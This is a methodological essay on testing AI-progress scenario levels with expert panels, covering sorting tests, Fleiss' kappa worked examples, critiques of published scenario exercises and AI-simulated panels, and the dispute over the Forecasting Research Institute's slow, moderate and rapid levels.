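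The panel should include the kinds of people who will use the levels, as well as AI specialists. The labour ministry might invite someone who evaluates AI systems, a labour economist, a manager who has introduced AI into an office, a trade unionist who knows clerks' daily work, and at least one person who expects much slower progress than the others. Ten members are enough to expose serious misreadings, but too few to measure agreement precisely.

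Each member then writes down what every level means, with one example that only just qualifies and one that only just fails. The ministry's top level requires AI to complete at least 80% of a sample of month-long office projects. One member might write that this level means AI now does 80% of office jobs, which confuses projects with jobs and capability with adoption. If three out of ten members make the same mistake, the wording probably caused it.

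Sorting cannot replace this step. If all ten members misread a level in the same way, they will sort the descriptions in perfect agreement, and the ministry will think the level is clear.

### Why experts judge alone first

Sorting in private and discussing afterwards follows the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the usual form, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, experts read the same briefing and each gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the estimates agree and differ, including the outliers' reasons. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and the experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Sorting six descriptions is much less work than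 estimating probabilities, so the ministry could probably finish two rounds in a few weeks.

One reason to have experts give their judgements privately is that majority opinion or a dominant individual can determine the consensus in an open meeting, and groups rarely document dissent, as Ross and Ross (2026) note in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*.

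There is also a statistical reason. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If ten experts judge independently, their correlation ρ is 0 and the variance of their average is a tenth of a single expert's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of a single expert's, which is a smaller reduction than two independent experts would give. Letting the experts talk before they judge tends to raise the correlation. In a sorting test it also spoils the measurement, because you can't tell nine people who copied a confident professor from nine who understood the definition.

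Discussion is still useful after the experts have answered privately, since one of them may have missed a word or know something the others do not. With the private answers on record, the organiser can see who changed their mind and ask why.

### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

In this invented example, the ministry has four levels. At the first, AI helps with single tasks; at the second, it does a day's routine work; at the third, it completes month-long projects that people set and check; and at the fourth, it does most office work with nobody directing it. Ten experts each assign six descriptions to these levels. For each description, the last column gives the share of the 45 pairs of experts who chose the same level.

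| Description | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drafts letters, which a clerk corrects | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| B. Processes invoices all day, but staff redo one in five | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| C. Answers routine emails all day and passes the hard ones to staff | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| D. Prepares a firm's annual accounts after a manager sets the task | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 62% |
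| E. Runs a payroll department and reports once a quarter | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 64% |
| F. Runs an insurer's back office with no staff | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 80% |

On average, 63% of pairs agree. Some of that agreement could be luck, because even experts who sorted at random would sometimes choose the same level. Fleiss' kappa, named after the statistician Joseph Fleiss, corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

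Here *P* is the average share of pairs that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. With *n* experts, of whom *n*ᵢⱼ put description *i* in level *j*, the share of agreeing pairs for one description is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

and *P* is the average of these shares over all the descriptions. To find *P*ₑ, take the share of all placements that fall in each level, square the shares and add them up. The experts made 60 placements, of which 18, 13, 11 and 18 went to the four levels, so *P*ₑ is 0.30² + 0.217² + 0.183² + 0.30², or about 0.26. Kappa is therefore (0.630 − 0.261) / (1 − 0.261), or about 0.50. The experts achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

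A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Textbooks often call 0.5 "moderate", but the figure depends heavily on which descriptions the panel rates. Six obvious cases would give a high kappa for almost any set of levels, so the organiser should include some that fall near each boundary. Kappa is also sensitive to individual descriptions when there are only six. Leaving out any one moves it to between 0.45 and 0.54.

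The organiser can find the level with the least agreement by calculating kappa for each level separately, counting only whether each expert put a description in that level or outside it. Here the results are 0.49, 0.27, 0.49 and 0.70, so agreement is lowest for the second level. Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements alike, whether experts are split between the first and second levels or between the first and fourth. Weighted measures of agreement count the larger disagreement more heavily. In this example nearly all the confusion is between neighbouring levels, so the unweighted figure slightly understates agreement.

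### Why a higher kappa does not justify a merger

The ministry could raise kappa at once by merging the levels that the experts confuse.

| Levels used | Pairs that agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 63% | 0.50 |
| Two lowest merged | 84% | 0.74 |
| Two middle ones merged | 66% | 0.48 |
| Two highest merged | 75% | 0.61 |
| Two lowest merged and two highest merged | 97% | 0.93 |
| One level for everything | 100% | Undefined |

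Merging the two lowest levels removes every disagreement about B and C, but only because the experts can no longer express it. Merging levels never lowers the share of pairs that agree, but it can lower kappa, as it does when the ministry merges the two middle levels, which the experts rarely confuse. A designer who keeps merging whichever levels the experts confuse will end up with very few levels and a very high kappa. With a single level, the experts would all agree, but the designer would learn nothing about the systems from the sort.

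The case for keeping a boundary also depends on whether it separates different outcomes or decisions. For example, the economists' growth forecasts are a reason to keep the boundary between slow and moderate progress, even if a panel found it hard to apply.

A low kappa may also have a cause the ministry can fix, such as an ambiguous word. Or there may be no fault, since a description exactly on a boundary should split the panel. Merging levels makes sense when rewriting has failed and little depends on the boundary between them.

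### Discussing the disputed cases and sorting again

The organiser would therefore ask the panel which words decided each answer about B and C. Suppose the experts who put B in the second level thought AI only had to work all day without a supervisor, while the others thought the work also had to be right. The ministry could rewrite the level so that AI must be right in at least nine-tenths of the cases it handles, but may pass hard ones to staff. B would then belong in the first level and C in the second.

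If the experts then split 8 to 2 in favour of the first level for B and 9 to 1 in favour of the second for C, and nothing else changes, kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Merging the two lowest levels would raise it to 0.74, but the ministry would then have three levels instead of four. The experts may remember the discussion, so the second sort should also include new descriptions that depend on the same distinction, such as one of a system that books travel all day and gets one trip in six wrong.

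It helps to ask experts for a sentence of explanation with every placement, because a disagreement over wording can look like one over substance. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware risk with panels of AI-simulated experts, whose answers differed systematically from those of the original human panel. They read the written reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguity about what the question assumed. After they reworded the question and ran it again, the estimates became consistent.

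Some experts will still disagree after they have settled what the words mean. The organiser should record those disagreements without trying to resolve them, because a panel that feels pressured to agree will produce a high kappa that the next group of readers will not match.

### Expert feedback on whole storylines

Published AI exercises have tested their categories in other ways. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios using morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into separate factors and examines the combinations. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. One of the nine was whether AI can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster. The staff dropped job loss because they considered it largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes.

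Each of the nine factors could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The staff removed those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working with two or three factors at a time. For example, they ruled out an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot speed up AI research. That rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations. The staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote each storyline out year by year.

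Outside experts received the first drafts in September 2024 and took part in structured feedback sessions that November. They were asked whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and whether the main actors behaved believably. Specialists also answered questions about their own fields, such as biological weapons or AI development in China. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Experts described a long, tense rivalry without war, so the centre wrote both endings.

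This was a useful test of the stories, but the experts did not sort anything, so it did not measure whether they could tell fast progress from gradual progress. The final paper, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that neither of the scenarios' two dimensions, speed of progress and concentration of development, has a precise definition. The staff had also discarded most combinations before the experts saw the drafts, so the experts could restore a missing future only if they happened to think of it.

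Asking people to explain the factors in their own words might have caught at least one inconsistency. The centre defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year in its list of factors, but as at least one year in its account of the combinations it discarded. Experts using different definitions would have tested different futures.

### Likelihood ratings are not a test of clarity

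Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar method with a much larger group. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as capability, speed of transition and international governance, each with three or four possible conditions (47 in all, by their count). They invited people from universities, AI companies, existential risk research groups and online AI alignment forums to estimate how likely each condition was and how large its impact would be. They received 79 sets of answers about likelihood and 42 about impact.

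| Dimension | Condition | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | Under 20 years | 42% | 0.78 |
| | 20–40 years | 66% | 0.59 |
| | Over 40 years | 43% | 0.34 |
| Speed of transition | Slow | 33% | 0.20 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 55% | 0.60 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 55% | 0.50 |
| | Fast | 45% | 0.88 |

The three likelihoods for the arrival date add up to 151%, although only one of the three can be true. Respondents may have judged the plausibility of each condition separately instead of dividing 100% among them. The definitions in the paper's appendix could also have contributed, because they overlap. They describe "less than 20 years" as before 2040, "20 to 50 years" as between 2035 and 2070, and "greater than 50 years" as before 2040, so AI that arrived in 2037 would fit all three. The last definition is clearly a mistake, but it also appears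 in *Definitions for Conditions*, an undated list of almost the same categories, so it went uncorrected through at least one round of editing.

A less obvious problem is that two of the capability conditions describe more than capability. The lowest condition is AI that stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, and the highest is AI as capable as humans in all domains. Between them are a "moderate" condition, which also includes a social effect, society struggling to keep pace, and an "AI ecology" of many interacting systems that reach human or superhuman ability. AI ecology combines how developers organise AI with how capable it is, so someone who expects many interacting systems with only moderate abilities has no obvious condition to choose. A sorting test would probably have revealed these problems. The likelihood ratings could not, because respondents who gave AI ecology 66%, the highest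 score in its dimension, could have had quite different systems in mind.

Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings for pairs of conditions and used a computer to group pairs with similar scores into four scenarios. Human-level AI had a likelihood rating of 51% and a competitive transition 55%, so the pair received 53%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be only 28%. Grouping by score also puts together futures that experts rate as similarly likely and serious, even if their technology has little in common. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups, so the result is not evidence that the future of AI divides naturally into four.

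The respondents did not test the definitions because the survey was designed to measure likelihood and impact. But even when the organiser asks about clarity, panellists may rate likelihood instead. Someone who thinks AI will never run an insurer's back office may call the ministry's top level "unclear" when they mean "absurd". The organiser can avoid this by asking, "If this system existed, which level would it belong to?", and leaving questions about probability until the panellists have finished sorting.

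### What a screen can detect when every card passes

A scenario writer may also check the categories without a panel. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested the public documents of five Western Australian universities against 15 scenario cards, which covered five kinds of activity at three levels. At the augmentation level, a person keeps control. At the delegation level, AI carries out a limited task while a person sets the goal and reviews the result. At the autonomous substitution level, AI has standing authority or acts in several settings with little review.

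Before using the cards, Poudyal scored each one 0, 1 or 2 on eight criteria, including its evidence base, plausibility, distinctiveness and whether it continued the escalation from one level to the next. To pass, a card needed at least 12 points out of 16 and no zeros. Every card he kept scored 15 or 16.

Such high scores could mean that the cards were excellent, that he had revised them until they passed, or that the criteria were easy to satisfy. The paper does not report how many cards failed, which would help distinguish these explanations. If none failed, the pass mark of 12 made no difference. Only two criteria, distinctiveness and continuity of escalation, directly measure whether the levels are separate, and a card could score a mediocre 1 on both and still pass with 14.

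The main difficulty is that Poudyal scored the cards he wrote. An author who thinks two levels are distinct will write them as separate levels and then give both full marks for distinctiveness. Poudyal acknowledges this and claims only that the cards conform to his protocol. He also fixed the cards and the scoring rules before examining the universities' documents, so he could not adjust the levels to suit the results.

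The ministry could test such a screen by planting faulty cards. It might describe one system twice in different words and assign the descriptions to different levels, or label a closely supervised system autonomous. If outside screeners had an independent 50% chance of catching each fault, they would miss all of five planted cards only about 3% of the time, so missing all five would suggest that the screen is close to useless.

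Poudyal's results give some evidence that his levels matter. The universities' documents provided a complete way to handle 16 of 25 cases of augmentation, four of 25 cases of delegation and no cases of autonomous substitution. The pattern varied by activity. When AI represented a student or acted under a student's identity, the documents failed at all three levels, so the boundaries between levels made no difference there. Because one person wrote the cards, applied them and judged the outcomes, a second coder might find a less regular decline.

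### Like-minded and tired panels

A panel of outside experts can share almost all of the author's assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations sought a mix of specialisms and excluded people employed in the AI industry, to keep out commercial interests. It reports a group of 20 and lists 18 names, three of them its own senior fellows. The list also includes Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who went on to write the OECD's scenarios, and Justin Bullock, a co-author of the Threshold 2030 report. These people know the subject well, but because of this overlap, finding similar categories in all three exercises would be weaker evidence than finding them with three independent panels. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in their sample, and recruiting through AI alignment forums probably attracted people who already took advanced AI seriously.

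Kappa cannot detect a shared outlook, since like-minded people tend to agree. Comparing groups within the panel can help. In the invented example, the experts split 5 to 5 over B, the system that processes invoices. If the five AI specialists all chose the first level and the five managers all chose the second, the two professions interpret the levels differently. If both professions split, the wording is more likely to be unclear to everyone. Recording each member's background before the sort makes this check possible.

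Fatigue is harder to identify because it looks like ordinary disagreement. Rating 47 conditions for both likelihood and impact takes 94 judgements. Fewer people completed the impact questions in the survey by Kilian and colleagues, who think this was because those questions required more speculation. Feedback from respondents supports that explanation, but fatigue could have caused the same drop. Some experts who agreed to help the Centre for Future Generations could not stay involved for all the months of feedback. Those who remain may be the most interested in the subject, so fatigue can also narrow the range of views.

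The ministry can keep the task short, with perhaps 12 descriptions, and shuffle them for each expert so that the same ones do not always come last. It can also repeat an early description near the end. If many experts place it differently the second time, the ministry should give their other late answers little weight.

### What AI-simulated panels can replace

Convening experts is slow and expensive, so some researchers have had AI models play them. Ross and Ross used a single model to simulate five specialists planning Germany's energy transition. The model identified 15 factors, such as public acceptance, and gave each three states, such as low, medium and high. The researchers instructed the simulated experts to challenge each other and kept the full transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words. Readers can therefore trace why the simulated panel defined each state as it did, which is rarely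 possible with a human workshop. But Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. The simulated experts also argued partly because they were instructed to.

Lorenz and Fritz did make such comparisons. They gave an AI model five personas, or descriptions of an expert to play, and had it estimate as each one how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The estimates from the two leading models they tested were off by about five percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20. The simulated panels also agreed with human ones on most questions in three earlier studies of expert opinion.

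When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the test, the estimates were no better than noise on two of the three cybersecurity tests, so the panels had relied heavily on knowing existing systems. In one test, the largest error came when an agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the sort of system a top level for 2030 describes. The simulated and human panels differed most where all of them were least certain, such as in long-range projections.

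Simulated people vary too little, which is a more serious weakness for a sorting test. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey. The persona's traits explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real answers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also found highly uniform answers, although adding more characteristics to a persona could increase the variety on some questions.

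More elaborate personas do not reliably solve the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared two models' answers with American responses to the World Values Survey. Giving the models personas brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse. These three studies concern public attitudes, so the effect on expert classification could be smaller. If it is similar, a simulated trade unionist will answer like a stereotype, and ten simulated experts will agree with each other more than ten real ones would, producing a higher kappa.

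The ministry can still use a simulated panel before it convenes the human one. A model can look for contradictory definitions, such as the two meanings of a narrow American lead, or draft descriptions of systems that fall just on either side of a boundary. It can also repeat the sort after every change of wording, which would exhaust a human panel. Even if the model finds no problems, the ministry would still need a human panel to test whether people understand the levels. Before relying on the model for later rounds, the ministry should have both panels sort the same first batch and check whether they split over the same descriptions, because two panels can have the same kappa even if one disagrees about invoices and the other about payroll.

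## The dispute over the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The slow, moderate and rapid levels come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. The levels drew their strongest criticism only after Murphy and colleagues published the first results on 10 November 2025. Within days, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about advanced AI, objected that even the lowest level assumed enormous progress. A second criticism, about how the report presented the answers, led the institute to correct the report by early December.

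### The three levels and the question

The panel's 339 experts consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. The first survey described what AI could do by the end of 2030 at each level.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
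|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Autonomous laboratories with human assistants make rapid improvements, but no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software | Half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside staff | Could replace nearly all staff | No human does better |
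| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels fit to publish after ordinary editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do both anywhere in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

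An ability counted only if its computing cost was no more than a suitable professional's salary in 2025 for the same working time. The system also typically had to be at least as reliable as professionals doing the task in 2025. This second condition fits badly with the slow level's household robots. A professional housekeeper can load a dishwasher without help, so a strict reader could decide that a robot needing help does not have the ability.

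The survey then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each level at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The question called for an overall judgement, even if progress was slow in some abilities and faster in others. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

### Whether the slow level is too high

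On 14 November 2025, Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the slow level already describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents who expected less progress than that had no level to choose. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow level by 2030 at well under 0.1%.

Murphy and colleagues had read the same description very differently. In their summary, slow progress meant that AI would "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements on 2025.

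The evidence differs by area. For robots, Bouchard cited forecasters on Metaculus, whose median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. But such a robot is closer to the moderate level than to the slow level, where robots work slowly and only in some homes. A Morgan Stanley analyst estimated that general-purpose humanoid robots for housework were about a decade away, but these too are closer to the moderate level.

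In software, the slow level was only a little beyond the AI of the time. It requires AI to complete half of eight-hour tasks. By METR's measure, GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete about 37%, and by February 2026 the leading model could complete more than half. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, so AI may still have fallen short of the slow level. But the slow level was too close to existing AI in software to be AGI, and it was more than a plateau because it included working household robots.

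### How well the replies hold up

One of the report's authors, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, pointed out that a best-match question does cover slower worlds. If AI in 2030 is no better than in 2025, slow progress is still the closest of the three descriptions, and the author trusted the panel to understand this.

If the panel understood the "best matching" condition, few of its experts shared Bouchard's view. Someone who was almost sure that AI would fall short of the slow level should have given that level nearly 100%, but in the panel's February 2026 survey, three quarters of the experts gave it 31% or less. Under this condition, however, the probability given to slow progress also includes all outcomes with less progress than the slow scenario describes. The author agreed that the report should have made the condition clear and promised to add it.

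Bouchard also suspected that the descriptions had influenced the answers, because people who see an ambitious "slow" level may treat it as the least that could happen. As a warning, Bouchard cited a 2023 survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The author replied that this reflected the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That distinction is fair, since nobody was estimating a one-in-a-million chance of slow progress, but the descriptions could still have had a smaller effect. Only an experiment with different versions of the question could measure that effect, and the author said that the panel's surveys were starting to include such tests.

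The author argued against adding levels, saying that longer surveys produce worse answers. The question already filled three and a half pages, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. A fourth description as detailed as the others would have added most of a page. But a commenter suggested a lowest level that could be described in one line, as no significant improvement in capability since 2025. Each respondent would have had to give only one more number, far fewer than in the economic survey by Karger and colleagues.

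The author added that other questions in the survey covered the extremes better. The panel forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 and its score on the FrontierMath mathematics problems. The median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a general stall. But an effect on society also depends on adoption, and a system can excel at mathematics while robots make no progress, so neither forecast gives a planner the probability that AI in general will fall short of the slow level.

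Finally, the author noted that some people thought AI had already reached the slow level. This counts against the claim that everyone would find that level ambitious, but it also shows how differently people read its description. Bouchard suggested that one reader might think AI can write a novel if it produces any novel-length text, while another expects a book that people would buy. Readers may also assume different success rates, or disagree about whether the listed abilities are the only ones AI has or a sample of thousands.

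Differing views of what AI can already do can make agreement about the future look like disagreement. Suppose every panellist expects enough progress by 2030 to raise AI by one level. Half of them think AI has already reached the slow level, so they predict moderate progress. The other half think it is still one level below, so they predict slow progress. The survey would show an even split over the pace of AI, although all the panellists expect the same amount of progress.

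### A share of votes or a probability

On 20 November, Bouchard raised another problem, which the forum writer titotal developed and took up with the institute. The report had presented the average answer for rapid progress as "a 23% chance", but the survey question was what percentage of the panel would choose that level. Bouchard compared this to an election, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

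A case with two outcomes shows the difference. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the expert expects 90% of panellists to choose the rapid level. If it is not, 15% will choose it anyway, because they are more impressed by AI than their colleagues or read the description differently. The expected share is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15% = 30%

The expert should therefore answer 30%, despite giving rapid progress only a 20% chance. This assumes that the institute scores answers by squared error, as titotal reports, which makes the average the best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two shares. In this example, the probability that rapid progress will be the panel's most common choice is 20%, because that happens only if progress really is rapid.

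The calculation also works in reverse. Let *v* be the predicted share, *a* the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it otherwise. The expert's probability of rapid progress is then

*p* = (*v* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The table applies this to a predicted share of 23%.

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
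|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The survey collected *v* but neither *a* nor *b*, so the same answer could come from someone who gives rapid progress a one-in-three chance or from someone who considers it very unlikely. The reported 23% equals the probability only if the panel made no errors or its errors happen to cancel out.

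Even this calculation assumes that respondents answered the question as written, and many probably did not. A footnote in the report mistakenly described the question as asking for a probability, and if the people who wrote the survey could make that mistake, so could the people who took it. One superforecaster admitted on the forum to making it. If everyone had, 23% would be close to the probability that the report claimed. The answers alone cannot show how many people read the question each way.

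Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, defended asking experts to predict how the panel will vote. The institute wants to score its forecasters, and in 2030 experts may still disagree about which level AI has reached, but anyone can count their votes. Karger also said that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens could still give useful information when asked how colleagues will answer. Both are good reasons to include the question, but its answer is not a probability of rapid progress. An expert who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will choose at random.

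To separate these beliefs, titotal proposed asking each expert for their own probability of each level, the probability that the panel will choose it most often, and the share of the panel that will recognise it if it arrives. The institute could report the experts' own probabilities as their beliefs about AI and, in 2030, score their answers about the panel.

By 2 December, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose rapid progress. Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report's findings, which rested on many other questions, and titotal agreed that it did not undermine the rest of the report. But the original reading had already spread, and in a blog post that month Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of a world close to the rapid level.

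### What a fourth level could have fixed

The two objections raise four separate design problems, and adding a level below "slow" would have fully solved only one of them.

| Design choice | Problem | Would a fourth, lowest level have solved it? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | A stall has no level of its own | Yes | Ask separately for the probability of a stall |
| Placement | The slow level includes household robots beyond those of 2025 | Partly; a stall would have a place, but the slow level would stay where it is | Make the slow level's robots less capable |
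| Wording | Readers disagree about whether AI has already reached the slow level | No | State success rates and test the descriptions on existing systems |
| Question format | A predicted share of votes looks like a probability | No | Ask for a probability |

If respondents applied the best-match rule consistently, a new level for "little change since 2025" would take its share entirely from slow progress. The average for slow would fall below 28%, and the figures for moderate and rapid would stay the same. If the moderate and rapid figures also fell, Bouchard would have been right to suspect that the original descriptions had raised people's expectations.

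The institute could test this by giving half of the panel three levels and the other half four. The middle half of the experts' answers for rapid progress in February 2026 ran from 10% to 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the 231 experts who answered that survey were split evenly, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 2 points. The test would probably detect a shift of six points but could easily miss a shift of two or three points.

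Adding a level for a stall would change expected economic growth little. Suppose a stall accounts for 10 of the 28 percentage points of probability given to slow progress, and growth in a stall would be 1.8% a year instead of the 2.0% that economists forecast under slow progress in 2050. Separating the two would lower expected growth by only 0.02 points. Suppose also that 3 of the 23 points given to rapid progress belong to a more extreme future with 10% growth, instead of the 3.5% forecast under rapid progress. Separating those would raise expected growth by about 0.2 points. The probabilities and growth rates for the extra levels are invented, but growth has more room to rise above the rapid forecast than to fall below the slow one. A level for a stall would matter more to a ministry deciding whether to subsidise data centres that could stand idle if AI stopped improving.

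The institute could have addressed the disagreement over wording more directly by asking a separate question about which level best matches AI today, with "below all of them" as a possible answer. It could then have compared forecasts among people who agree about the present. If those who think AI has already reached the slow level also expect much more rapid progress, part of the apparent disagreement about 2030 is a disagreement about what AI could do in 2025.

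The author who replied on the forum said that the institute had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but that such additions also lengthen the survey. One extra multiple-choice question would have added little length. The economic survey included five factual questions about current technology, such as the length of the software tasks that AI could complete. These questions test knowledge of the technology rather than how people interpret the levels. Two economists may both know that AI can complete software tasks of a few hours and still disagree about whether it can do half of one-day freelance jobs.

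### How the institute used the levels in 2026

Karger and colleagues kept the three descriptions for their economic survey and added no lower level. They removed the words "in 2025" from the reliability condition but kept them in the cost condition. A reader could therefore compare AI's reliability with that of professionals in 2030 rather than 2025, which may be a harder standard.

They also asked for the probability that each level would win the panel's vote, instead of its share of the vote, and reminded respondents to consider both uncertainty about AI and possible disagreement among the experts. The survey began in October 2025, before the forum posts, so the dispute does not explain the new format. The new question was clearer, but it was shown with the earlier vote shares, and an economist who used those as a guide to probabilities would have repeated the confusion titotal described.

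Another new question asked respondents to divide 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics according to how much progress in each would affect the economy. The answers could help a designer classify AI that is strong in some of these areas and weak in others. If economists gave robotics few points, for example, weak household robots would be a poor reason to classify otherwise capable AI as slow progress in an economic forecast.

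In early 2026, the longitudinal panel answered the shorter version of the economic survey. Its experts' median answers were about 24% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. These are close to the average vote shares of 28%, 49% and 23% from 2025, though medians and averages are not strictly comparable. The question had changed from asking for a share to asking for a probability, which would have led the expert in the two-outcome example to lower the answer for rapid progress from 30% to 20%. The panel's answers changed little, which fits the suspicion that many respondents had been giving probabilities from the start. But their expectations of AI may also have risen in the meantime and hidden the effect of the new question.

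The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute asked when the rapid level would arrive, instead of which of the three levels would best match 2030. A timeline question lets sceptics name a distant year without accepting the slow level as a minimum. But the answers don't show whether slow or moderate progress is more likely before then, so the question cannot replace the three levels in an exercise that needs forecasts for each.

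The same survey asked for the probability that more than 50% of panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80% and, assuming it happens, expected it by 2050. This event either happens or does not, unlike a predicted vote share, so a probability makes sense and the institute can check the result by counting votes. Respondents still have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology, since AGI could exist for some time before most panellists agree that it does.

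The median date of 2050 is a forecast for AGI, which differs from the rapid level. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour, whereas an ability at the rapid level can cost no more than a professional's salary. It also doesn't require robots, so AGI could arrive while household robots still had trouble with dishwashers.

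## Which feedback should change the levels, and how

Critics of the slow, moderate and rapid levels asked for an extra level, clearer descriptions and a different question, and no single change could have met all three requests. Before changing anything, a designer has to work out the reason for each comment. For example, a panellist who calls the labour ministry's top level "unrealistic" may have misread it, in which case the ministry should reword it. If the panellist means that employers would never allow it, that is a reason to separate capability from adoption. If the panellist simply expects slower progress, the level can stay as it is, with a lower probability.

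### Sorting comments by what they are evidence of

The comments below are invented responses to the four levels from the panel test: help with single tasks, a day's routine work, month-long projects, and most office work with nobody directing it.

| A panellist's comment | What it is evidence of | Remedy | Question to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does a day's work count if someone has to redo part of it?" | Unclear wording | Reword the level | Do other panellists explain the level in conflicting ways? |
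| "Where do I put AI that is no better in 2030 than it is now?" | A missing level | Add a level | Would the ministry act differently in that future? |
| "I can't think of a system that fits the third level but not the fourth." | Two levels that experts cannot tell apart | Merge them | Has rewording failed, and does little depend on the boundary? |
| "Software we bought this year already does a day's routine work." | A boundary in the wrong place | Move the boundary | Does the software pass the level's own test of cost and reliability? |
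| "AI could run the back office, but no regulator would let it." | Two questions mixed into one scale | Split the axis | Can the panellist answer each question separately? |
| "That won't happen by 2030." | A belief that the level is unlikely | Keep the level and change its probability | Could the panellist classify such a system if it existed? |

Dealing with comments about wording first helps, because the other comments are hard to interpret until everyone understands the level the same way. Doubts about likelihood can wait until last. When a panellist writes "that won't happen by 2030", the organiser should ask what would prevent it. An answer like "the software will still make too many mistakes" is a forecast about capability, but if the answer is "customers will insist on talking to a person", the panellist is forecasting adoption, and the level may be mixing the two questions.

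The number of people who make a comment matters for some problems and not for others. A reader who finds a contradiction is right even if everyone else missed it. In its 2026 scenarios, for example, the Government Office for Science states that it raised the access score of *Slow Burn*, a future of slowed progress, from 1 to 2, but the score in the scenario is 3. If a panellist thinks a level is unlikely, however, the ministry should combine that opinion with everyone else's. For a misplaced boundary, one well-documented system that passes the level's test is enough to show that AI has already crossed it, but several people's impression that AI is "nearly there" is not.

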